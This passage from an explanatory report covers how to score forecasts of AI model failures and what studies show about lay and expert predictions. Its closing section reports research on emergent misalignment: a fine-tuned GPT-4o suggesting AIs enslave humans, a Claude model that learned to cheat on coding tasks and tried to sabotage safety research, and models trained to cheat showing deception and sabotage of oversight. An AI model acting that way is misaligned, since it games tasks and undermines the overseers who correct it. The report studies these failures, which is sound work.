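In the example there are 5 × 95 = 475 such pairs. B and C rank the failure higher in 356 of them, tie in 113 and rank it lower in 6, so their AUC is (356 + 56.5)/475 = 0.87. A ties every pair, which gives 0.5, the value for someone who can't tell the cases apart. The curve plots the share of failures above a threshold against the share of successes above it, as the threshold falls. For comparison, ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European weather centre, shows temperature forecasts with an AUC of 0.859 for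 days 5 to 11 and 0.593 for days 19 to 32.

AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so C would still get 0.87 if every 80% became 3% and every 30% became 2%. A high AUC also doesn't mean that most warnings are correct. B and C flagged four of the five failures and 6 of the 95 successes. If they flagged the same proportions of 100,000 replies containing 207 failures, they would catch about 166 and raise about 6,300 false alarms. Only one warning in 39 would be right, compared with four in ten in the example.

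### Skill relative to a baseline

Lu warns that Brier scores from question sets of different difficulty are not directly comparable. The uncertainty term varies with the failure rate, and so does the score a forecaster would get by guessing that rate every time. On questions with a 5% failure rate, this constant guess scores 0.0475, so an expert who scores 0.06 has done worse. On questions of which half end in failure, it scores 0.25, so a lay person who scores 0.15 has done much better.

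The usual remedy is a skill score:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score)/(baseline's score)

When the baseline is the overall failure rate, Brier skill equals resolution minus miscalibration, all divided by uncertainty (*More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, 2021).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5% for all | 40% for ten, 1% for ninety | 80% for ten, 30% for ninety |
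| Percentage correct | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0339 | 0.1250 |
| Log loss | 0.199 | 0.122 | 0.435 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Miscalibration (Brier) | 0 | 0.0000 | 0.0911 |
| Resolution (Brier) | 0 | 0.0136 | 0.0136 |
| Brier skill against a constant 5% | 0% | 29% | −163% |

This baseline is unfair to A, because nobody knows the overall rate until the results are in. Suppose the previous model failed on 20% of such questions. Someone who assumed no change would score 0.07, and A's skill against that baseline would be 32%. A can't say which answers will be wrong but did foresee that the new model would make far fewer mistakes, so it makes sense to report skill against both baselines.

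### Recalibrating an alarmed expert

C's forecasts are easy to correct. The model fails 40% of the time when C forecasts an 80% chance of failure, and 1.1% of the time when C forecasts 30%. Replacing C's forecasts with those frequencies lowers the Brier score from 0.125 to 0.0339, matching B's. No such correction would help A, because A's forecasts contain no information about which answers are wrong.

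Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend isotonic regression for forecasters who use many different probabilities. The procedure sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and replaces each with the observed failure rate at that value. If a higher forecast has a lower failure rate than the one before it, the procedure merges the two. For example, if 3 of 10 cases failed at a stated 60% and only 2 of 10 at a stated 80%, all 20 get 25%. It repeats this until the rates never fall as the forecasts rise. The data determine the groups, so nobody has to choose their boundaries.

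One set of rain forecasts for Niamey is a real counterpart to C. Dimitriadis and colleagues scored 86 days of forecasts from the European weather centre, which combines 52 runs of a leading weather model. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from guessing the same chance of rain every day. When the stated chance of rain was between 17% and 38%, it rained on only 12.5% of days. But the forecasts separated wet days from dry ones better than two of the three rival methods did. Recalibration would lower their score to 0.200, which is better than those two rivals would score after the same correction.

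That figure is too favourable because it uses the same days to learn and test the correction. This is acceptable for diagnosing problems in a set of forecasts, but a correction meant for future use needs a test on separate data, as *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) points out. Organisers would learn C's correction from one batch of questions and apply it to the next. One batch of 100 is too small for this, because with one failure in ninety cases, the true rate behind C's "30%" could plausibly be anything from 0.03% to 6%. The correction may also go out of date if a new model fails more often, or if C sees the scores and becomes less alarmed.

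Some experts may deliberately exaggerate the chance of failure because they think a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. CAWCR gives airport fog as a case where squared-error scores penalize such forecasts heavily and the share of events caught may be more useful. For model failures, though, it's better for experts to report the probability they believe and for users to account for costs when deciding what to check. Suppose that checking an answer costs 1 unit and always catches an error, while a missed error costs 20. Checking is then worthwhile when the probability of an error is above 5%. Someone relying on B checks ten answers and misses one error, at a total cost of 30. Someone relying on C's raw numbers checks all 100 answers, at a cost of 100, the same as checking none and missing all five errors. C's knowledge of the weak spots doesn't help with this decision until someone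 recalibrates the forecasts.

### Forecasts of rates

Squared error is nearly useless for judging a forecast that gives a single failure rate for thousands of replies. If someone predicts 2 failures per 100,000 replies and the result is 20, the Brier score is only 0.00000003 worse than for a perfect forecast, even though the developer would find ten times as many failures as expected.

The multiplicative error of a forecast is the larger of *r*₁/*r*₂ and *r*₂/*r*₁, where *r*₁ is the predicted rate and *r*₂ is the observed rate. Predicting 2 and observing 20 gives a factor of 10, and so does predicting 20 and observing 2. A perfect forecast gives 1. OpenAI's study of simulated deployment reports its errors this way. The largest was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking.

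The ratio is zero or undefined when a count is zero. A common fix is Jeffreys smoothing, which turns *K* failures in *N* replies into a rate of (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). If a test run of 100,000 replies contains no failures and a later sample of the same size contains two, the smoothed rates are 0.5 and 2.5 per 100,000, and the error is a factor of 5. The older Laplace method, which adds a whole failure instead of half a failure, would make it a factor of 3. Organisers should therefore fix the method in advance. Sample size also affects the result, since zero failures in 10,000 replies would give a Jeffreys rate of 5 per 100,000.

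Multiplicative error also takes no account of chance. A forecast of 1 per 100,000 is off by a factor of 3 if the sample happens to contain three failures, which could easily be bad luck. The binomial likelihood allows for this by asking how probable the observed count would be if the forecast rate *p* were correct. The average loss per reply is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*

This is the log loss described earlier, with the same probability assigned to every reply. OpenAI's team used it for its registered tests, and Williams and colleagues explain that it is easier to test statistically than a ratio.

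Scoring forecasts by likelihood ranks errors differently from scoring them by the ratio of forecast to outcome. With 100,000 replies, forecasting 2 failures and observing 20 adds 28 units to the total loss, compared with a perfect forecast, while forecasting 20 and observing 2 adds only 13. Likelihood therefore penalizes underestimates more than overestimates by the same factor, which seems reasonable for safety. The loss also grows with the failure rate, so forecasting 200 and observing 2,000 adds about 2,800 units. An average over many kinds of failure will mostly reflect the common ones, even if the rare ones are more serious. Multiplicative errors are also useful to someone who cares equally about each kind.

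### Comparing two groups

When experts and lay people answer the same questions, the comparison should use the difference between their scores on each question. Let *d*ᵢ be the lay group's average Brier score on question *i* minus the experts' average. The experts' estimated advantage is the mean of the *d*ᵢ, and its standard error is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the *d*ᵢ and *n* is the number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for comparing two language models, and the same reasoning applies to two groups of people.

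Pairing the groups' scores by question makes the comparison more precise because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose each group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, and the correlation between the groups' scores is 0.5. The differences then also have a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.01 − 0.01) = 0.10. If the groups had answered separate sets of questions, the corresponding standard deviation would have been 0.14, and each group would have needed twice as many questions for the same precision.

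To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, a study needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *s*²/δ²

independent questions. For a mean Brier difference of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10, that is about 785. A difference of 0.02 would need only about 200, and one of 0.005 more than 3,000. Forecasting contests are often much smaller. Lu cites an estimate that in a tournament with 50 questions, a forecaster whose answers contain a good deal of random noise would still beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

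Questions about model failures are rarely independent. In OpenAI's data, the rates of hate, harassment and extremism all rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. An expert who guessed that a new model would be more permissive could get all three right from that one guess. Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating each set of related questions as one unit. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error about three times as large. A study with questions that closely related would need nine times as many of them, or nearly 7,100 instead of 785. Asking about more models would usually be more efficient than asking more questions about one.

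With only a few clusters, these formulas become unreliable, and a sign-flip test is safer. If the two groups were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore tries every combination of plus and minus signs (512 for nine differences) and counts how often the mean difference is at least as large as the observed one. When questions are related, the signs within a cluster have to flip together.

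Asking more questions doesn't make up for having too few forecasters. If people within each group differ in true accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.02, a comparison of ten experts with ten lay people has a standard error of 0.009 from the choice of people alone, however many questions each person answers. That is nearly as large as the difference of 0.01 that the study is meant to detect. With 100 people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.003.

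Testing each kind of failure separately raises the chance of a false positive. If experts and lay people are equally good at forecasting 20 kinds of failure, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Under Holm's correction, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/20 to count as significant, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such a correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

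### Individual and pooled forecasts

Averaging several people's forecasts improves the score even if none of them knows more than before. For any question,

score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − variance of the forecasts

Suppose one person forecasts a 10% chance that a model will fail, another forecasts 50%, and the model doesn't fail. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their pooled forecast of 30% scores 0.09. The improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts. Lu notes that crowds typically score better than individuals in forecasting tournaments. If the average forecast of 800 lay people scores better than a single red-teamer's forecast, that therefore doesn't show that lay people understand models better.

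Experts can forecast better than lay people individually but worse when each group's forecasts are pooled. Suppose experts have an average Brier score of 0.12 and mostly agree, with a variance of 0.01, while lay people average 0.15 and disagree widely, with a variance of 0.05. Pooling lowers the experts' score to 0.11 and the lay people's to 0.10. A developer would then do better to consult an expert if they can ask only one person, but to survey the public if they can ask many. A study needs to report both comparisons and use pools of equal size, for instance by repeatedly drawing ten people at random from each group.

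### Questions that have not resolved

All of these scoring formulas require a known outcome, so nobody can yet score a forecast of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070. Showing that experts disagree with superforecasters doesn't reveal which group is right. Agreement within a group doesn't establish accuracy either, because people who read the same arguments can make the same mistake.

Even after the deadline, the result of one such question would be only weak evidence about which estimate was better. Hickman's two methods gave probabilities of 16.1% and 1.7% for an existential catastrophe. If none happens, their Brier scores will be 0.026 and 0.0003. The lower estimate will have a much better score, but the outcome is only about 1.2 times as likely under that estimate as under the higher one (98% against 84%).

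Scoring long-range questions early can also favour forecasters who expect failures. Suppose that forecasters answer 50 questions in 2026 about whether various failures will occur by 2030, and the organisers publish scores in 2028. By then, the only questions with a definite answer will be those where the failure has already happened. Forecasters who gave high probabilities to everything will score best, even if they did so only out of alarm. The organisers should wait until all the deadlines have passed, or ask from the start what will happen by 2028.

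## How people without AI expertise predict failures

Most people who rely on AI models have no training in how the models work. In experiments, people without this training can tell failures from successes a little better than chance, but a simple rule often does as well or better. Their mistakes tend to come from expecting AI to struggle where people struggle and to choose what people would choose. Only one of these experiments, a small study of teaching, separated people with graduate training in computer science from the rest. It reports how much each group improved but not which forecast better, so we can't tell whether AI specialists would have been more accurate. The AI systems tested are also out of date. The newest, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and the oldest is a small game-playing program. The results are therefore better evidence of how people reason about AI than of how today's models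 fail.

### Guessing whether a landing will fail

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, tested how well people predict individual outcomes in the video game lunar lander, in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to set it down between two flags. In June 2022, 119 students from universities in and around Zurich each played 30 rounds. They then watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by a human operator and 20 by an AI, a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. Each recording stopped after 50% to 75% of the flight, and the students guessed whether the landing would succeed. They got no feedback between guesses but earned money for accuracy.

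Students who knew which landings were the AI's correctly predicted 54.2% of its failures, compared with 65.9% of the human operator's. They correctly predicted 61.6% of the AI's successful landings and 69.8% of the human's. The experimenters had chosen recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often, so a difference in success rates can't explain the gap.

Random guessing would have been right half the time. But 60% of the landings succeeded, so someone who guessed "success" every time would have scored 60%. The students' overall accuracy on the AI's landings was

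0.6 × 61.6% + 0.4 × 54.2% = 58.6%

When people without AI expertise predicted whether the AI's landings would fail, they scored slightly worse than if they had made the same guess every time. They did clearly better on the human's landings, scoring 68.2%. Their guesses about the AI still contained some information, because they predicted failure for 54.2% of the landings that failed and only 38.4% of those that succeeded. This corresponds to an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the human's landings.

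The AI was probably harder to predict because it flew differently. People usually steadied the craft above the landing pad and then came down. The AI tended to leave the area between the flags and slide back along the ground, so a landing that was going well could look like a failure halfway through. Prejudice against machines doesn't seem to be the cause, because a second group of students, who didn't know whether a person or the AI was flying, correctly predicted 57.5% of the AI's failures and 66.2% of human failures.

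The students did not notice the difference. When Kandul and colleagues asked them how many of their guesses were right, they gave nearly the same number for the AI as for the human. Students who landed more often in the game themselves were no better at predicting either one, but they claimed higher accuracy, by about two percentage points for each 10-point increase in their own landing rate. Most students never landed successfully, however, so the study can't rule out that an expert player would have recognised the AI's strategy.

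People may do better when the task is simpler. According to Kandul and colleagues, people predicted a machine's behaviour well in Zhou and Firestone's 2019 study of image classification, but much worse in a study of real-time strategy games. A picture contains everything the classifier has to work with, whereas the result of a landing also depends on what the AI does next.

### Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for AI

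People who have never studied language models may base their forecasts of a model's failures on how difficult a task is for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit "human projection". They tested it with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults, recruited online, who got it wrong.

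The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of them at every level of difficulty. How hard a problem was for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in whether ChatGPT got it right. The best simple forecast would therefore have been an 18% chance of failure on every problem, including those that nearly every adult could solve.

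Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance on problems and 222 to predict that of a randomly chosen person. For each additional percentage point of adults who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chance of success by 0.65 points, and of ChatGPT's by 0.32 points. They evidently understood that an AI might differ from a person, since they lowered their estimates for ChatGPT only half as much. But no adults failed the easiest problem and 92% failed the hardest, so a slope of 0.32 implies that ChatGPT's success rate would be about 29 points lower on the hardest, when in fact it hardly changed.

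In the model that Dreyfuss and Raux use to explain this, the difficulty that a person imagines a task to have for an AI is

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the projection. At λ = 0 the person judges the AI's difficulties correctly, and at λ = 1 they treat it as another human. The second part of the model is an assumption about ability, which teachers also make when they mark tests. Able students do better on everything, and failing an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

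Projection also distorts what people learn from a failure. Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. They expect a strong AI to solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak AI to solve 70% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. If the AI fails an easy problem, the probability that it is strong falls from 50% to 5/(5 + 30), or 14%. If it fails a hard problem instead, the probability falls only to 40/(40 + 80), or 33%. This reasoning is sensible for a student, but it was wrong for ChatGPT in 2023, whose failures on easy problems were no more informative than its failures on hard ones.

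Each participant predicted how ChatGPT or a person would do on one problem, then revised the prediction after seeing the result on another. Participants lowered their estimates more after a failure on an easy problem and raised them more after a success on a hard one.

Feedback doesn't always correct this habit. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions each about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and were told after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, only 55% of participants settled on this policy. Another 34% gave it every problem, apparently because they had seen it beat humans on hard problems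 and concluded that it must also beat them on easy ones. When the experimenters described the same AI as a "black box", 73% settled on the best policy and 15% gave it every problem.

Strange errors seem to have a similar effect outside mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some saw errors a person might make, like explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others saw stranger errors, like answering that question with advice on baby food. A different group of parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless. The strange errors reduced participants' belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the humanlike ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw strange errors asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw humanlike ones.

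These parents were less clearly mistaken. The experiment measured trust and use, not the accuracy of forecasts. Dewey was mostly accurate, so anyone who dismissed it because of a few strange answers was too pessimistic, but in other cases strange errors might be a sign of a worse chatbot. The maths experiments are better evidence because they compare people's expectations with a known pattern of failures.

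How much people err by projecting human difficulty onto AI depends on the model. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that their 2023 results describe the best AI systems, although they cite more recent research in which AI struggled with tasks that were easy for people. If a new model failed mainly on problems that people find hard, projection would produce good forecasts. Researchers therefore need to measure how closely a model's failures follow human difficulty before they treat projection as an error. The same check would be useful for specialists who rate how hard a question is.

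### Generalising from one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people infer from a single answer across a much wider range of subjects. Participants recruited online first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the link between what people have seen and what they then expect. They collected 18,972 examples of it, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

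For most pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to the first didn't change people's estimates of how it would do on the second. Seeing it answer a question about a television comedy, for example, doesn't make people revise their view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to choose more of the pairs for later rounds of the survey. People's generalisations were regular enough for this fairly simple program to predict. On 492 held-out pairs, BERT predicted whether people would revise their estimates with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the model being judged had answered the first question correctly.

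Wrong answers had more effect on people's estimates than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT's average predicted probability that people would revise their estimate was 46% after an error and 32% after a correct answer. In one case that resembles the reasoning in the maths experiments, BERT predicted that people would learn little about a hard chemistry question from a right answer to an easy question about colour, but would be more likely to change their minds after a wrong one.

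Such inferences can make a better model less reliable in practice, because people choose which questions to give it based on what they expect it to get right. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second is better because it can also do multivariable calculus, although it cannot do the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a few problems may conclude that it is good at all mathematics.

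Suppose this user has 100 questions of each type. With the first model, they ask only the arithmetic questions and get 100 right answers. With the second, they ask all 300 and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good, the second model is the better choice. If it does more harm, the user would have been better off with the weaker model, whose limits they understood.

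To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate *b*, the probability of a right answer that people would expect after seeing one answer. Each question scores *b* when the model gets it right and α(1 − *b*) when the model gets it wrong, and the researchers rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α reflects how serious a mistake is. At α = 1, a user should rely on the model when they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, and at α = 99 only when they think it is more than 99% likely.

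With equal weights, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models (0.569), and the small model Alpaca scored lowest (0.466). At the 99% threshold, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4 (0.392 versus 0.379). All eight models date from around 2023.

The reversal is small, although the headline claim that more capable models can do worse might suggest a much larger one. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 mean that people would have given the questions each model got wrong roughly a 60% chance of success, one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4. The estimates also come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions per model. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's greater ability did not make its failures easier to foresee.

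The score also isn't strictly proper, since at equal weights someone who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right would get the best expected score by saying 100%. Vafa and colleagues report similar results with a form of log loss. A more serious limitation is that participants saw only one answer from an unnamed model. Regular users see hundreds of answers and might learn where a particular model fails.

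### Expecting AI to choose as people do

Experience did not improve predictions in the one experiment that measured its effect directly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* concerns a related kind of forecast, in which people predict what a model will choose when a problem has no correct answer. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made decisions about small amounts of money. They then predicted the average choice that an AI chatbot would make for a human user in the same situations. They saw the chatbot's instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the actual average. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which answered without written reasoning.

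| Problem | Average human choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens out of 100 bet on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens out of 100 given to a stranger | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 |
| Number chosen when the winner is closest to two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

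Participants made large errors in both directions. They expected GPT-4o to bet three times as much as it did and to cooperate five times as often, but to give away only half as much when the stranger received double. In each of the nine problems that participants had faced themselves, their average prediction was close to the average human choice, only 8% to 20% of the way from it to GPT-4o's choice.

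Someone who knew nothing about people or AI could have answered with the midpoint of the scale each time, such as 50 tokens out of 100. In seven of the ten problems, that answer would have been closer to GPT-4o's choice than the average prediction was.

Participants also projected their own preferences onto the chatbot. A person who gave away 10 more tokens than average, out of 100, predicted GPT-4o would give away about 3.5 more. The pattern held for a problem participants had never faced, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. In September 2025, another 300 people predicted the choices of other humans. They projected their own preferences about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Most of the error about GPT-4o therefore came from assuming it would behave like an average person.

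People who used AI at least two days a week were no more accurate than the rest, and neither were paying subscribers. The estimated effects were close to zero and precise enough to rule out a large advantage. This fits with how little ordinary use reveals about a model's choices, since a user rarely asks the same question twice and never sees the average answer. Errors were about 15% smaller among the 11% of participants who copied text from the study's web page, some of whom may have pasted it into a chatbot.

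Experience may still help people foresee some failures. For example, users may get better feedback on factual errors, at least when they check the answers. But researchers can't treat heavy users as experts without testing them first.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Direct teaching might help people learn more about a model's failures than ordinary use does. Stringham and colleagues tested such teaching with GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model that was already old when they published. For each of 20 multiple-choice questions, participants recorded whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied short descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised applying them, and judged the same 20 questions again. With three possible responses, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

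Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, and the average gain was large compared with the variation between people (Cohen's *d* = 0.88). Participants without graduate-level training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it. Results varied widely by topic.

| Topic | Accuracy before teaching | Accuracy after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
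| Questions that fit none of the descriptions | 0% | 63% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Computer science (high school) | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Statistics (high school) | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People who are taught a general pattern in a model's performance have to recognise which questions it covers as well as remember it. One description said that the model did well on questions related to sociology, and participants apparently applied this to moral scenarios, which none of the descriptions mentioned. They expected failure in 16 of their responses on this topic before the teaching and in only three afterwards. Similarly, a warning about quantitative calculations seems to have misled them about statistics and machine learning.

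The overall improvement may have been smaller than it looks. Each set included five questions that fitted none of the descriptions. Participants got these right if they recognised that no description applied, which nobody could do before reading the descriptions. If these questions made up a quarter of the overall score, the rise from 0% to 63% on them would have added about 16 points, roughly the whole average gain. The study also had no untaught group that answered the questions twice, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them again.

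The results also don't show that the general public would benefit. Stringham and colleagues first tried to recruit participants online, but in a pilot with six people, many gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, they trusted only two of six responses. They instead recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who could ask questions about the task. Lay forecasters in other studies may also do badly partly because they misunderstand the task.

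An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from teaching people about the same model with the same descriptions. The results differ mainly because the two studies measured different things. Mozannar and colleagues counted how many questions a person answered correctly with the AI's help. Suppose a model gets 40% of algebra questions right, and a user who knows no algebra would get 25% by guessing among four answers. If teaching persuades this user to distrust the model and guess instead, they have learned to foresee its failures, but their score falls from 40% to 25%. A user who foresees the failures but still uses the AI, because they have no better option, scores the same as before.

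The quality of the descriptions also matters. Stringham and colleagues tested whether the automatic method that produced them could recover known failure patterns. Its average score was at best 3.25 on a scale where 5 is a perfect match. Giving GPT-4o a list of the model's errors and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, and came close to 4.

Even perfect descriptions of a model's failures help only if the failures form patterns worth learning. Stringham and colleagues looked for school-maths skills on which a model got at least one problem in three wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors on a set of 4,900 problems. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors, so a user who had learned that pattern would have had no warning of the other 88.8%.

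## How safety researchers, red-teamers and subject specialists predict failures

People with relevant training might avoid the mistakes that lay forecasters make, but few studies have checked. The evidence on AI safety researchers is one small survey about one experiment, and there seems to be none on red-teamers. The best evidence on subject specialists comes from scientists who rated how predictable some laboratory results were. Their ratings turned out to match where AI models went wrong. This evidence can show how well experts make these judgments, but not whether lay people would have done worse.

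### A result that experts did not expect

The survey was about emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on 6,000 examples in which a user, seemingly a beginner, asks for simple code. The assistant supplies code with a security hole and never mentions it.

The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Owain Evans, whose team ran the experiment, described some of the answers in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, the model sometimes replied that AIs should enslave humans. It sometimes listed leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Evans told the podcast AXRP (2025) that most answers were still normal, and that the model often chose Gandhi and Martin Luther King as dinner guests. Without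 the extra training, GPT-4o gave practically no misaligned answers in thousands of attempts.

The researchers trained three other versions of GPT-4o as controls: one on secure code, one on the same insecure code but with users who had asked for it (for a computer security class, say), and one to comply with harmful requests. None of them showed more than trivial misalignment on the main questions, so insecure code alone doesn't explain the change. The change seems to depend on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who didn't ask for it and probably won't notice.

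Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that "a pre-registered survey of experts failed to predict this result". In a 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes it more modestly as "a little survey". He says his team asked people to predict the outcome without telling them that it had been surprising, and the respondents didn't expect the result. He doesn't say how many people answered, what they specialised in, which options they had or how sure they were.

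Nobody can score the forecasts without those details. Someone who gave broad misalignment a 2% chance and someone who gave it 40% would both count as not expecting it, but their log losses would be 3.9 and 0.9. The second person would have scored only slightly worse than someone who said 50%.

Other evidence also indicates that specialists hadn't foreseen the result. Evans knows of no theory or argument that predicted it, and his team found it by accident. They were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and wanted to know whether a model trained to write insecure code would say so. In the blog post *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, one of the researchers recalls asking the model how aligned it was with human values, though he no longer remembers why. It rated itself much lower than the original GPT-4o had. A colleague then suggested asking for a napalm recipe. The model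 refused, but when they asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, it eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer.

The researchers could easily have missed the failure. The final wording of that question produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so ten attempts would have had a 40% chance of producing at least one. The effect was also very weak in models trained on 2,000 examples instead of 6,000. Unlike any survey respondent, these researchers had prepared the training data themselves and had access to the model, but they still did not predict the failure before they came across it.

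### How much one surprise can show

The survey covered only one experiment, famous for its surprising result, so it doesn't measure how well the experts would predict the results of ordinary experiments. In most of those, "nothing much will happen" may be the right answer. It was right for three of the four versions of GPT-4o, counting the controls.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of cases, training 17 models on 32 datasets and measuring 16 types of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Training made the measured failure clearly more common in only about 22% of the cases in their test set, so an expert who always predicted no clear increase would have been right about 78% of the time. The 22% isn't a natural base rate, because the researchers chose the datasets and included some that were deliberately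 harmless. Still, an expert could be wrong about the insecure code and have a good record overall.

Even for insecure code, the experts' answer was close to correct for models other than GPT-4o. The referees of Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* noted, in reports *Nature* released with the paper, that every other model gave misaligned answers to about 3% or less of the pre-registered questions. Later training data had a much stronger effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports small models that were misaligned 40% of the time after training on three new datasets. Domingues and colleagues point out that the measured rate also depends on the grader, the threshold and the prompts.

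No forecaster would think to ask about some of the details that matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed enough to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Much of this effect came from a difference in the length of the replies in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. An expert who correctly understood why the effects of bad examples spread could still have forecast the experiment's result wrongly.

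The survey suggests that its respondents had no reliable theory of how narrow training generalises, since such a theory would have made them at least somewhat suspicious of the insecure code. If most of them shared the same mistaken assumption, asking more experts of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because averaging forecasts only removes errors that differ from person to person.

The result began to look more predictable after it was public. One referee for *Nature* called the spread from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising". Another report described the effect as unexpected and the observation as original in the first round, but in the second round the same reviewers wrote that it wasn't surprising after all. They cited a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which had found a single direction in models' internal activity that governs refusal. They argued that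 narrow training could therefore easily make a model unlearn refusal in general.

Anyone forecasting from that argument would have predicted the wrong failure. A model that had unlearned refusal would help people make napalm, but the model trained on insecure code mostly refused harmful requests and misbehaved when people asked it harmless questions. One of the control models did comply with harmful requests, but it behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model.

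Soligo and colleagues offer a better-tested explanation. They found that a model can learn to misbehave in only one area, but that general misalignment fits the training data with smaller changes to the model and is more robust to disturbance. Training therefore tends to produce general misalignment. In an earlier talk with the same title, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) cautioned that they had not validated their measures for prediction. We do not yet know whether this explanation would help an expert forecast the next case.

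Forecasters would need more than a simple rule that narrow misbehaviour spreads, because that rule would have been right about only one of two experiments on cheating at coding tasks. Evans describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became broadly misaligned, to the point of trying to sabotage safety research. But according to Betley's reply to the referees, OpenAI researchers who trained models to cheat on real coding tasks found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

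Evans also mentions a failure that Anthropic's own staff overlooked. The company uses some models internally that answer every request, including harmful ones, to find out how dangerous a model without safeguards could be. In 2026 these models turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which nobody had intended or realised. Nobody had recorded a forecast, so this isn't a test of accuracy, but it suggests that knowing about emergent misalignment doesn't automatically lead people to look for it in the models they use every day.

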